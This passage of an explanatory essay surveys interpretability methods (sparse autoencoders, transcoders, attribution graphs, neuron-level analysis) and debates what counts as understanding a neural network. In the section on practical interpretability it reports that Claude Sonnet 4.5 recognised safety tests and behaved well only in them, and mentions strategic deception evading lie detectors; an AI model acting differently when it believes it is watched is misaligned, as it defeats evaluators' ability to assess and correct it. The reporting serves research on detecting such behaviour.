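Each d is the direction of one feature, each f is that feature's strength, and b is a constant baseline. The directions form the dictionary, which usually has far more entries than x has numbers. To find the strengths, the autoencoder subtracts a baseline from x, multiplies the result by a table of learned weights, adds a constant and applies a function such as ReLU.

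Training adjusts the weights and the dictionary to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here x̂ is the rewritten activity, so the first term is the error. The second term penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The feature directions are fixed at length 1. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use a little of every feature, and the result would be no easier to read than the neurons. Some versions have no penalty and keep only the few largest strengths.

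In the earlier example of three colours stored in two neurons, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) when red and green are both on. A dictionary of the three colours can rewrite this as 1 × red + 1 × green, with no error and a penalty of 2λ. Adding a fourth direction, yellow, lets the dictionary rewrite it as 1 × yellow, still with no error but with a penalty of only λ. Training would favour yellow even if the rest of the network used red and green separately. So a low loss shows that a dictionary describes the activity briefly, but not that the network uses those features.

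### From describing a layer to doing its work

An autoencoder describes activity without explaining how the network produced it. If a layer receives 3 and outputs 9, an autoencoder trained on the output learns to turn 9 back into 9. A transcoder learns to turn 3 into 9, so it can take the layer's place.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives each feature two lists of numbers. The encoder vector determines how strongly the feature responds to the layer's input. The decoder vector, multiplied by that strength, is what the feature adds to the output:

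z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

layer's output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the layer's input and z is the list of feature strengths. The rows of W_enc are the encoder vectors, and the columns of W_dec are the decoder vectors.

In a transformer, transcoders replace the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which contain the network's neurons. Each MLP or attention layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later layers take their input from it.

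### Anthropic's replacement model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced every MLP layer of a language model at once with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. Training minimised the error summed over all the layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The researchers used up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

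The replacement model keeps the original attention layers and substitutes the transcoder's output for that of each MLP layer. The best replacement for the small model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easily predicted tokens.

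Small errors also build up, because each layer works from the slightly wrong output of the layers before it. As a rough illustration, if 17 steps each succeed 96% of the time, all 17 will succeed only about half the time.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore studied individual prompts with a corrected version, the local replacement model. At every layer and position, they added an error term equal to the original output minus the transcoder's. If one number in a layer's output should be 7 and the features produce 5.5, the error term is 1.5. They also froze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from the others.

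These corrections make the local model's output match the original network's exactly by adding whatever was missing, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right. The corrections also stay fixed when a feature is removed. If that feature contributed 2, the local model's number falls from 7 to 5, while the original network's might fall to 4 or not change at all. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may use different mechanisms, so they tested their conclusions by changing features in the original network.

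They drew the results as attribution graphs, which show how much each active feature, input token and error term contributed to later features and to the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for "36+59=", one main kind of path computes the last digit from 6 and 9, another estimates the size of the sum, and the two combine to give 95.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. That would fit if the model added the 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, while the other paths still indicated a number in the nineties. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed separate paths for the last digit and the size of the sum, but it did not fully predict the effect of disturbing one of them.

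The graphs also leave out part of the computation. They show what information attention moved between positions, but not why. Even after the researchers removed the less important parts, a graph often had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

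A cross-layer design can also hide steps. Suppose a network computes B from A, then C from B. A feature for A could contribute directly to the later layer's output for C, which would give the right answer with fewer active features. The graph would then show A leading directly to C and omit the intermediate step, B.

### How much performance is lost

Replacing even one layer can make a model much worse at predicting text. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, using Pythia 160M, a small language model with public checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. Substituting a transcoder for one MLP layer made the model predict text only about as well as a checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. Passing the residual stream through one sparse autoencoder reduced it to about the level of a checkpoint trained on 10%.

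Larger models have had similar drops in performance. In 2024, OpenAI researchers passed GPT-4's activity through an autoencoder with 16 million features, and GPT-4's performance fell to that of a model trained with about 10% of the computing power. These comparisons are more useful than the percentage of activity an autoencoder reproduces, because a small part of the activity can have a large effect on the output.

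### Replacing a layer with written descriptions

Paulo and Belrose then tried something closer to rebuilding from an explanation. Their transcoder had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active at a time. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature based on examples of text that activated it. Another language model used the descriptions to predict how active each feature should be on a given piece of text. The researchers then replaced the transcoder's own feature activations with these predictions.

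The result was about as bad as setting the layer's output to zero. The descriptions were too vague about when a feature should be inactive. Even if the predictor identified 99% of the inactive features, it would switch on about 330 by mistake, ten times as many as should be active. In practice it identified about 80%, which implies more than 6,500 mistakes. The researchers reduced these mistakes by rescaling the predictions to match how often each feature is really active, but this also switched off many features that should have been on.

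This experiment shows why a replacement fitted to activity is weaker evidence of understanding than a rebuild from an explanation. The transcoder and the written version had the same features and decoder vectors, but the transcoder worked much better because its encoder weights contained information missing from the descriptions. The transcoder would work just as well without any descriptions. By contrast, Olah's curve detectors depended on the explanation because their weights came from it.

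A fitted replacement is still useful because it gives people parts to examine and test. Only those tests can show whether the replacement works by the same mechanism as the original network.

### One network, many explanations

If only one good replacement existed, finding it would be strong evidence that it matched the original. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could check every candidate circuit.

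Researchers found 85 circuits, parts of the network that each compute XOR perfectly on their own. They also found 25 ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates, each of which fitted the neurons' activity exactly.

Next they started from two known ways to compute XOR and looked for each in the network. The first checks that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that the inputs are not both 1 (NAND). The second looks for "only B" and "only A" separately:

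| A | B | OR | NAND | Only B | Only A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers tested each match by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network and checking that the outputs agreed. They found 159 perfect matches between groups of neurons and the two algorithms, with several for each algorithm. One network with known settings therefore has several explanations, which differs from degeneracy in the lobster's stomach, where different settings produce the same rhythm.

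Training on the same data can also produce different dictionaries. In the 2025 study *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each had only 30% of their features in common. The colour example suggests one way this could happen, since one dictionary might contain red and green and another yellow. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on total strength agreed more than those that kept a fixed number of features, so the disagreement depends partly on the method.

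A deeper problem is that a direction may not have a fixed meaning. The autoencoder's formula assumes that doubling a feature's strength gives more of the same thing. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that steered towards one task each, but towards an unrelated task when added together.

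Training can find unusual directions that a network's normal activity never uses, so this doesn't show that ordinary features behave this way. But it is a reason to be cautious about experiments that push features far outside their normal range, such as those in which Ameisen and colleagues reversed a feature's value, as they often did, instead of setting it to zero.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies to the problem of multiple explanations. One pragmatic reply is that an explanation only has to predict what a network does or help people control it, so several can be good enough. Paulo and Belrose take a similar view of dictionaries, which they treat as useful ways to divide up activity rather than complete lists of what a network uses. People who want a single explanation could instead adopt stricter criteria or require it to pass several kinds of test.

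The pragmatic reply seems right when the rival explanations make the same predictions. If they disagree about the effect of a change nobody has tried, researchers can try that change. XOR is also an extreme case because its only four possible inputs rule out few explanations. A harder task would rule out more, but a larger network would contain many more candidate circuits, so it's unclear whether the problem gets better or worse with size.

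### The return to single neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries of learned features because many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) judged that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand, and *NeuronScope* (2026) still starts from this problem. But several studies in 2026 found that researchers had underrated neurons.

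Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed in January that circuits made of neurons can be as small as those made of autoencoder features. They used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones and fixed the rest at their average activity. The score, called faithfulness, was:

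faithfulness = (score with circuit − score with nothing) ÷ (score of full model − score with nothing)

The scores measure how strongly the model prefers the right verb. Suppose the full model scores 5, the circuit scores 4.6, and a model with every neuron fixed scores 1. The circuit recovers 3.6 of the 4 points between the fixed model and the full model, so its faithfulness is 0.9. A circuit with about 200 neurons had a faithfulness of nearly 1.

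Earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage because they used the output of each MLP layer, after the layer had mixed the neurons' activity together. Measuring the neurons before this step made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap. Neurons also need no error terms, because they are the network's original parts.

In October, Nick Cammarata, who had helped start the study of circuits in image models, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Treating each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous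 measure.

Cammarata attributes most of the change to better tools and newer models. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things may have grown outwards from one idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents this account as a working hypothesis. The percentages also depend on what counts as one job.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by using them to make predictions. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Software agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.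 When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activity simulated from its description, they reversed 73% of the recoverable damage.

This is much better than Paulo and Belrose's result, but the tests were different. Tigges and colleagues simulated single neurons where they were strongly active, whereas Paulo and Belrose replaced a whole layer at once. Small errors that do little harm in one neuron could still ruin a layer.

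*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about both a password-cracking tool and the Gospels. In each case it makes the model more likely to say "John", as in John the Ripper or the Gospel of John. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

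*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by the same researchers, found that neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

### How many neurons does one prediction need?

Even if each neuron is readable, an explanation of a prediction could be too long to read. Tigges and colleagues found that their model's error rose by only 2.9% when they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts. The group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token if their error may rise by the same 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number:

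| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The group also found that the model Tigges and colleagues tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 8%, if the count includes an always-on expert that the original test left unchanged.

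These numbers suggest that a complete account of one ordinary prediction in a large model would involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. They are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job, which the group has not yet tested, and with the 200-neuron circuit, which only covered the choice between two forms of a verb.

The choice of test material also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that a main reason to study these models is that they can behave unexpectedly in new situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not fit it in those situations.

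### When features and wiring share the same units

If most neurons are readable, researchers could use the same units to study meaning and wiring. They could label the network's own neurons and read the connections between them from its weights. The result would be like a connectome that also listed each neuron's job and the exact strength of every connection. Two laboratories studying the same network would also be working with the same units, which they can't assume when each trains its own dictionary.

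But the connections would still be hard to interpret. Neurons in different layers communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a typical transformer compresses its features in the stream rather than in the neurons. In the colour example, a neuron that adds red to the stream also lowers the reading of a neuron that detects green by 0.5. The calculated connection between them is real but may serve no purpose.

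Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measures this interference in a trained one-layer transformer. The model was rewritten as direct connections between its tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favoured "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection only made the predictions worse.

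Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats, a unit of prediction error, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. The researchers still estimated that the rewritten model had more helpful connections than the original had parameters. The rewritten model used transcoder features, but neurons would have the same problem because they share the same residual stream. Readable units may therefore make the description of a network clearer without making it shorter.

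Using neurons doesn't make circuits unique either, since all the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found were made of neurons. Readable neurons would, however, remove the doubt about whether the units come from training the dictionary.

### Methods that read without rebuilding

Two other methods from 2026 help show what a model is representing, but neither rebuilds its computation. One is the Jacobian lens, described in Transformer Circuits Thread's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in activity would affect the model's final layer, averaged over 1,000 texts. This produces one table of numbers per layer, which replaces all the later layers and turns the layer's activity into a ranked list of words.

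In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the copied text. Researchers can also use the lens to change what a model does. When they asked the model to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared in the lens. After they replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

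This is good evidence that the model uses what the lens finds. But seeing "nine" and then "seven" shows the order of the steps but doesn't explain how the network squares three. The directions the lens mainly uses also account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. The table replaces the later layers only in a narrow sense, because it shows what the activity tends to make the model say and does not reproduce what those layers do with that activity.

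The other method, the natural language autoencoder introduced by Anthropic (2026), does rebuild activations. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to recreate the activation from the description alone. Training rewards closer matches. The information needed to recreate the activation has to be in the text itself, rather than in features as in an ordinary autoencoder.

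However, the text describes the network's state at one moment, not how the network reached it or what it will do next. The reward also depends on the match, not on whether the description is true. The two models learn together, so a false statement could survive if the second model learned to use it as a clue. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) therefore scores made-up content separately from usefulness and writing quality.

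## Is a working equivalent the right standard of understanding?

Many people who study brains or artificial networks don't think that understanding a system means being able to build one. Some think it is enough to know how the system learns. Others want a short description of the system, or only the ability to predict and control what it does.

### Knowing how a network learns

Konrad Kording, who helped run the microprocessor study, later suggested that neuroscientists may be trying to understand the wrong thing. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can learn to read such code and adapt it to new problems. The trained network has millions of weights, and in 2019 nobody could explain how those weights distinguish a cat from a dog.

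Lillicrap and Kording think the code is easier to understand because it is short, while the trained network may have no short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a set of rules like this for Go, and any short list leaves out many rules that would improve play. Everyday knowledge is similar. No general principle implies that balloons can be rubber or foil, or that clowns often hold them, so a brain or network has to store these facts one by one.

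Human DNA, by contrast, holds at most about 6 billion bits (750 megabytes), and most genes probably have nothing to do with brains. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying the rules of development and learning. For a connectome, this would mean focusing on large-scale anatomy and recurring wiring patterns, which genes probably determine, more than on the exact connections between individual neurons.

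Learning can explain facts about brains that recordings alone do not. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes a network that Katharina Dobs's team trained to identify 450 types of object and 1,700 celebrities. The network developed separate units for faces, as the brain does. The team then trained a network to categorise foods, expecting no separate units because nobody had found a food area in the brain. The network developed separate units for food anyway, and other researchers have since found areas of the human brain that specialise in food.

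But someone can know how to train a network without knowing what it has learned. Very similar training produced some networks that add by the Clock method and others that add by the Pizza method. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a more practical example, the image model CLIP. Its developers had trained it to predict which text accompanied each image on the internet, but a paper label with the word "phone" could make it classify an apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in other images.

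Lillicrap and Kording's argument is also weaker for the worm. Most of the worm's neural connections recur from animal to animal, so they can't be records of one worm's experience.

On one point, Lillicrap and Kording agree with people who want to build a working equivalent. They say that a useful description of trained networks would let programmers write powerful networks directly, without training. Olah did this for curve detectors two years later. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested whether an AI model, Astra, could choose a network's weights itself. It reports that Astra solved all 478 problems based on weights that a program had written, but that its success rate on problems based on learned weights fell as the problems got harder. This fits the view that learned weights are harder to describe than weights written by a program. Lillicrap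 and Kording also thought that an AI might one day understand networks that people never could.

### Explanations shorter than what they explain

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect understanding with compression. In their view, people understand a set of observations when they have a shorter account that lets them reproduce the observations or predict new ones. They use the example of a pendulum. A camera that records its position 100 times a second for an hour produces 360,000 numbers. If the swings are small and there is no friction, one formula can replace them all:

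position = A cos(2πt/T + φ)

Here t is the time, and we need to specify only three numbers: the size of the swing (A), the time it takes to go back and forth once (T), and the starting point (φ).

An explanation should be short, but it should also generalise to cases outside the original data. A zip file of the recording is shorter than the recording, but unzipping it only gives back the recording. The formula gives the pendulum's position next week. Since T grows with the square root of the pendulum's length, physicists can also predict that a pendulum four times as long will take twice as long to swing.

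For neural networks, Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a condition they call explanatory faithfulness. The explanation must match the network's activity at every layer as well as its final output, which is close to requiring a mechanistic equivalent. They also argue that each network has a single underlying explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the many explanations Méloux and colleagues found for one tiny XOR network.

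The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq thinks it is too early to worry about how to balance an explanation's length against its accuracy. Bushnaq likens people who wonder how GPT-4 can talk to a 17th-century scholar looking at a Toyota Corolla. The scholar needs the principle of the combustion engine, not a description of every plate and cable. For language models, Bushnaq wants a sketch of a program that could talk and that a person could write without a training process. Writing that program would be a rebuild from an explanation, though probably of something much simpler than GPT-4.

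The comparison assumes that language models have a principle to find, but their ability to talk may come from a vast number of separate rules of thumb. Comparing an explanation's length with the blueprint's may also be a mistake. Research on compact proofs instead compares the explanation's length with the work of checking what the network does on every input, and even a long explanation can save much of that work.

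Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that interpretability depends on an unproved conjecture that people can understand all or most of what matters in a network's behaviour, given enough time and good explanations. They call this conjecture Explanatory Optimism. It would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no explanation could make clear to a human.

### Predicting without explaining

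Some people question whether explanations are worth the effort. Gessell, in *(Behind The Stage of) Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience*, would choose a model that predicts that people will get dementia over one that explains why they do. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (2026), values understanding but suspects that the public would be content with predictions that led to new drugs. The two main US science agencies have a combined budget of more than $50 billion, about 250 times that of the national arts agency, and Zador doubts that the beauty of understanding is why society spends this much.

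Prediction and understanding used to improve together in neuroscience, but the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that they no longer do. *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) discusses decoders, programs that read activity in the brain's motor cortex and use it to move a robotic arm. For nearly three decades, researchers used a simple decoder that assumes each neuron has a preferred direction of movement and that its activity follows the cosine of the angle between that direction and the intended one. The decoder draws an arrow in each neuron's preferred direction, scales it by the neuron's activity and adds up the arrows.

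For example, suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, and a person intends to move right and upward, at 30° above horizontal. Relative to their baselines, the neurons' activities are 0.87, 0.5, −0.87 and −0.5. The arrows add up to 1.73 to the right and 1 up, an angle of 30°. With a second neuron that prefers right, the total would be 2.6 to the right and 1 up, and the arm would move at only 21°.

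The decoder assumes that neurons follow a cosine exactly and that their preferred directions are evenly spread. Both assumptions are false, but the decoder still worked surprisingly well, partly because the brain compensates for the uneven spread while the device is running. Artificial networks now predict neural activity much more accurately, but even their builders often can't explain how. Chirimuuta concludes that accuracy trades off against understanding, and that simplified models can provide understanding even when they aren't literally true.

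Accurate predictions are not enough for some practical purposes. Zador describes a transformer that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when the team adapted it to work out the force of gravity, it implied different laws for different subsets of the data. People could use such a model to track planets but not to send a rocket to the moon.

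A prediction is closer to an explanation if it still holds after someone intervenes. The Transmitter's *Trading places* gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug that relieves Parkinson's symptoms by raising dopamine and can also cause headaches. An algorithm could use the headaches to predict relief, but it would fail if patients took a painkiller. Dopamine would still predict relief, because it is part of the cause. Similarly, a model that predicted dementia from an early symptom could help doctors plan care without identifying what to treat.

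### Judging by practical use

Interpretability researchers are having a similar argument about their own field. In late 2025, Neel Nanda, who had worked out how a small network adds, announced that the team he leads at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse engineer whole networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should judge methods by how much they help with concrete tasks.

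The team's main example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activity that represented being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They did this while understanding little of what was happening inside the model. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

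The DeepMind team learned little from making its own sparse autoencoders more accurate, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. It learned more from practical tasks. For example, the team had expected detectors built from sparse autoencoder features to work better on new kinds of data, but they mostly didn't.

However, researchers can succeed at a task without making progress on the problem behind it. Google DeepMind itself warns that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only open admissions and still miss strategic deception. Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that this approach will keep the methods that beat simple alternatives, whether or not they produce understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world.

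The Sonnet result is a good argument for practical tests, but controlling a system isn't the same as understanding it. Someone can warm a room by turning a thermostat's screw without knowing that the thermostat contains a magnet. But some of the tasks the team recommends do test understanding. In one, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and others who didn't know it had to find it.

### Mechanisms and intelligibility

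Philosophers of science have a more precise account of explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) defines a mechanism as a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon. A good account of a mechanism also shows how to change the phenomenon. To find a mechanism, researchers divide a behaviour into smaller functions and match each function to a part. Kästner and Crook add recomposition, in which researchers use what they have learned to put the system back together. In this account, rebuilding a system is one step towards explaining it, but not a complete test of understanding.

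Williams and colleagues also deny that a network has one correct set of parts. A neuron's firing can be a single step in an explanation of behaviour, or it can itself be explained by channels opening and closing in the cell's membrane. The best level depends on what researchers want to know. Their view is convincing when one explanation fills in the details of another, but less helpful when two explanations at the same level disagree about what a part does, as happened with XOR.

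The philosopher Henk de Regt proposes that a theory is intelligible if scientists can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculations. Chirimuuta notes that Feynman also endorsed this idea. The simple decoder meets this standard because anyone who knows how it works can see that extra neurons preferring right will pull the arm to the right. An oracle that always gave correct predictions but no reasons would not meet it.

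Intelligibility depends on the person as well as the theory. An experienced physicist can foresee consequences of a theory that a student can't, and a model that seems opaque today may become intelligible as people get used to it. A theory can also be intelligible and wrong, so researchers still have to check its predictions against the real system.

### Can a complex system have a short explanation?

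In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large AI models are too complex for this kind of explanation. They point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone could hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation were complete, engineers could probably make the model much smaller. A summary also tends to leave out rare cases, where many of the risks are. They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons.

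Lillicrap and Kording agree that a short account is unlikely, but their reasons also cast doubt on this alternative. Temperature and pressure can summarise a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. Each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life, so there may be no similar summary of how a brain performs complex tasks. A description of large-scale patterns could miss rare cases just as easily as a description of circuits.

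*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers, defends the attempt to understand networks fully. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not try to explain the MLP layers. In weight-sparse models, about six channels and neurons are now enough for behaviours of similar complexity. The comparison is not entirely fair, because researchers trained these new models to be readable.

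The essay also compares understanding a network to using a debugger, a tool that lets programmers inspect a program as it runs. Without one, they have to print a few values at a time, which may mislead them. A fix that works for unknown reasons may also stop working without warning, which matters because future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones. But the essay concedes that full understanding might be impossible and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures.

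A commenter on the essay objected that no human can hold all the detail an AI absorbs from the world. Looking up only the relevant part would not completely solve this, because being certain of an answer requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. This seems right about what certainty requires, but an explanation can be useful without making us certain.

The argument from file size is also weaker if a model's knowledge can be separated from the way it uses that knowledge. Someone can understand how a library's catalogue works without having read the books. An account of a language model might have a short explanation of how it finds and combines facts, and a very long list of the facts themselves. The size of the weights shows only that the list must be long. Whether real language models divide this neatly is unknown.

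### A perfect worm that nobody can summarise

Suppose engineers measure every synapse, channel and chemical signal in a worm and build a perfect simulation. It correctly predicts how each neuron would respond to any food, drug or injury. But nobody can describe how it works in terms any simpler than the simulation itself. The standards disagree about whether the engineers understand the worm:

| Standard | Do they meet it? | Why |
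|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic equivalent | Yes | Every part matches and responds correctly to changes |
| Rebuild from an explanation | No | They copied measured values |
| Knowing how it learns | Partly | They know how synapses change, but not how the nervous system developed |
| Compression | Disputed | The simulation is no simpler than the worm, but much shorter than a record of everything the worm could do |
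| Prediction | Yes | The simulation is always right |
| Practical use | Yes | They can try out any treatment before using it |
| Mechanistic explanation | Partly | They know the parts, but not which ones matter for which behaviour |
| Intelligibility | No | They can't foresee a result without running the simulation |

The theoretical neuroscientists Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli considered almost the same case. Chirimuuta reports that they would be reluctant to say anyone understood how behaviour arises from a brain if the only way to predict the behaviour were to simulate every detail of the brain.

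The simulation would still be very useful, because it would give worm researchers the kind of access that interpretability researchers already have. They could silence any combination of the 302 neurons, although testing every combination would take about 8 × 10⁹⁰ runs. The Transmitter's *Trading places* warns that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit completely grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The worm may be far from the worst case, but researchers would need good ideas about what to test even with a perfect simulation.

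If a summary of the simulation exists but nobody has found it yet, the engineers are like someone who can run the 6502 processor but has not noticed that it contains an adder. If no summary exists, the intelligibility standard implies that nobody will ever understand the whole worm, though people could still understand simple parts of it, such as its response to touch. Counting perfect prediction as understanding would avoid that conclusion, but it implies something even harder to believe, that the engineers understand the worm completely without being able to say what any single neuron is for.
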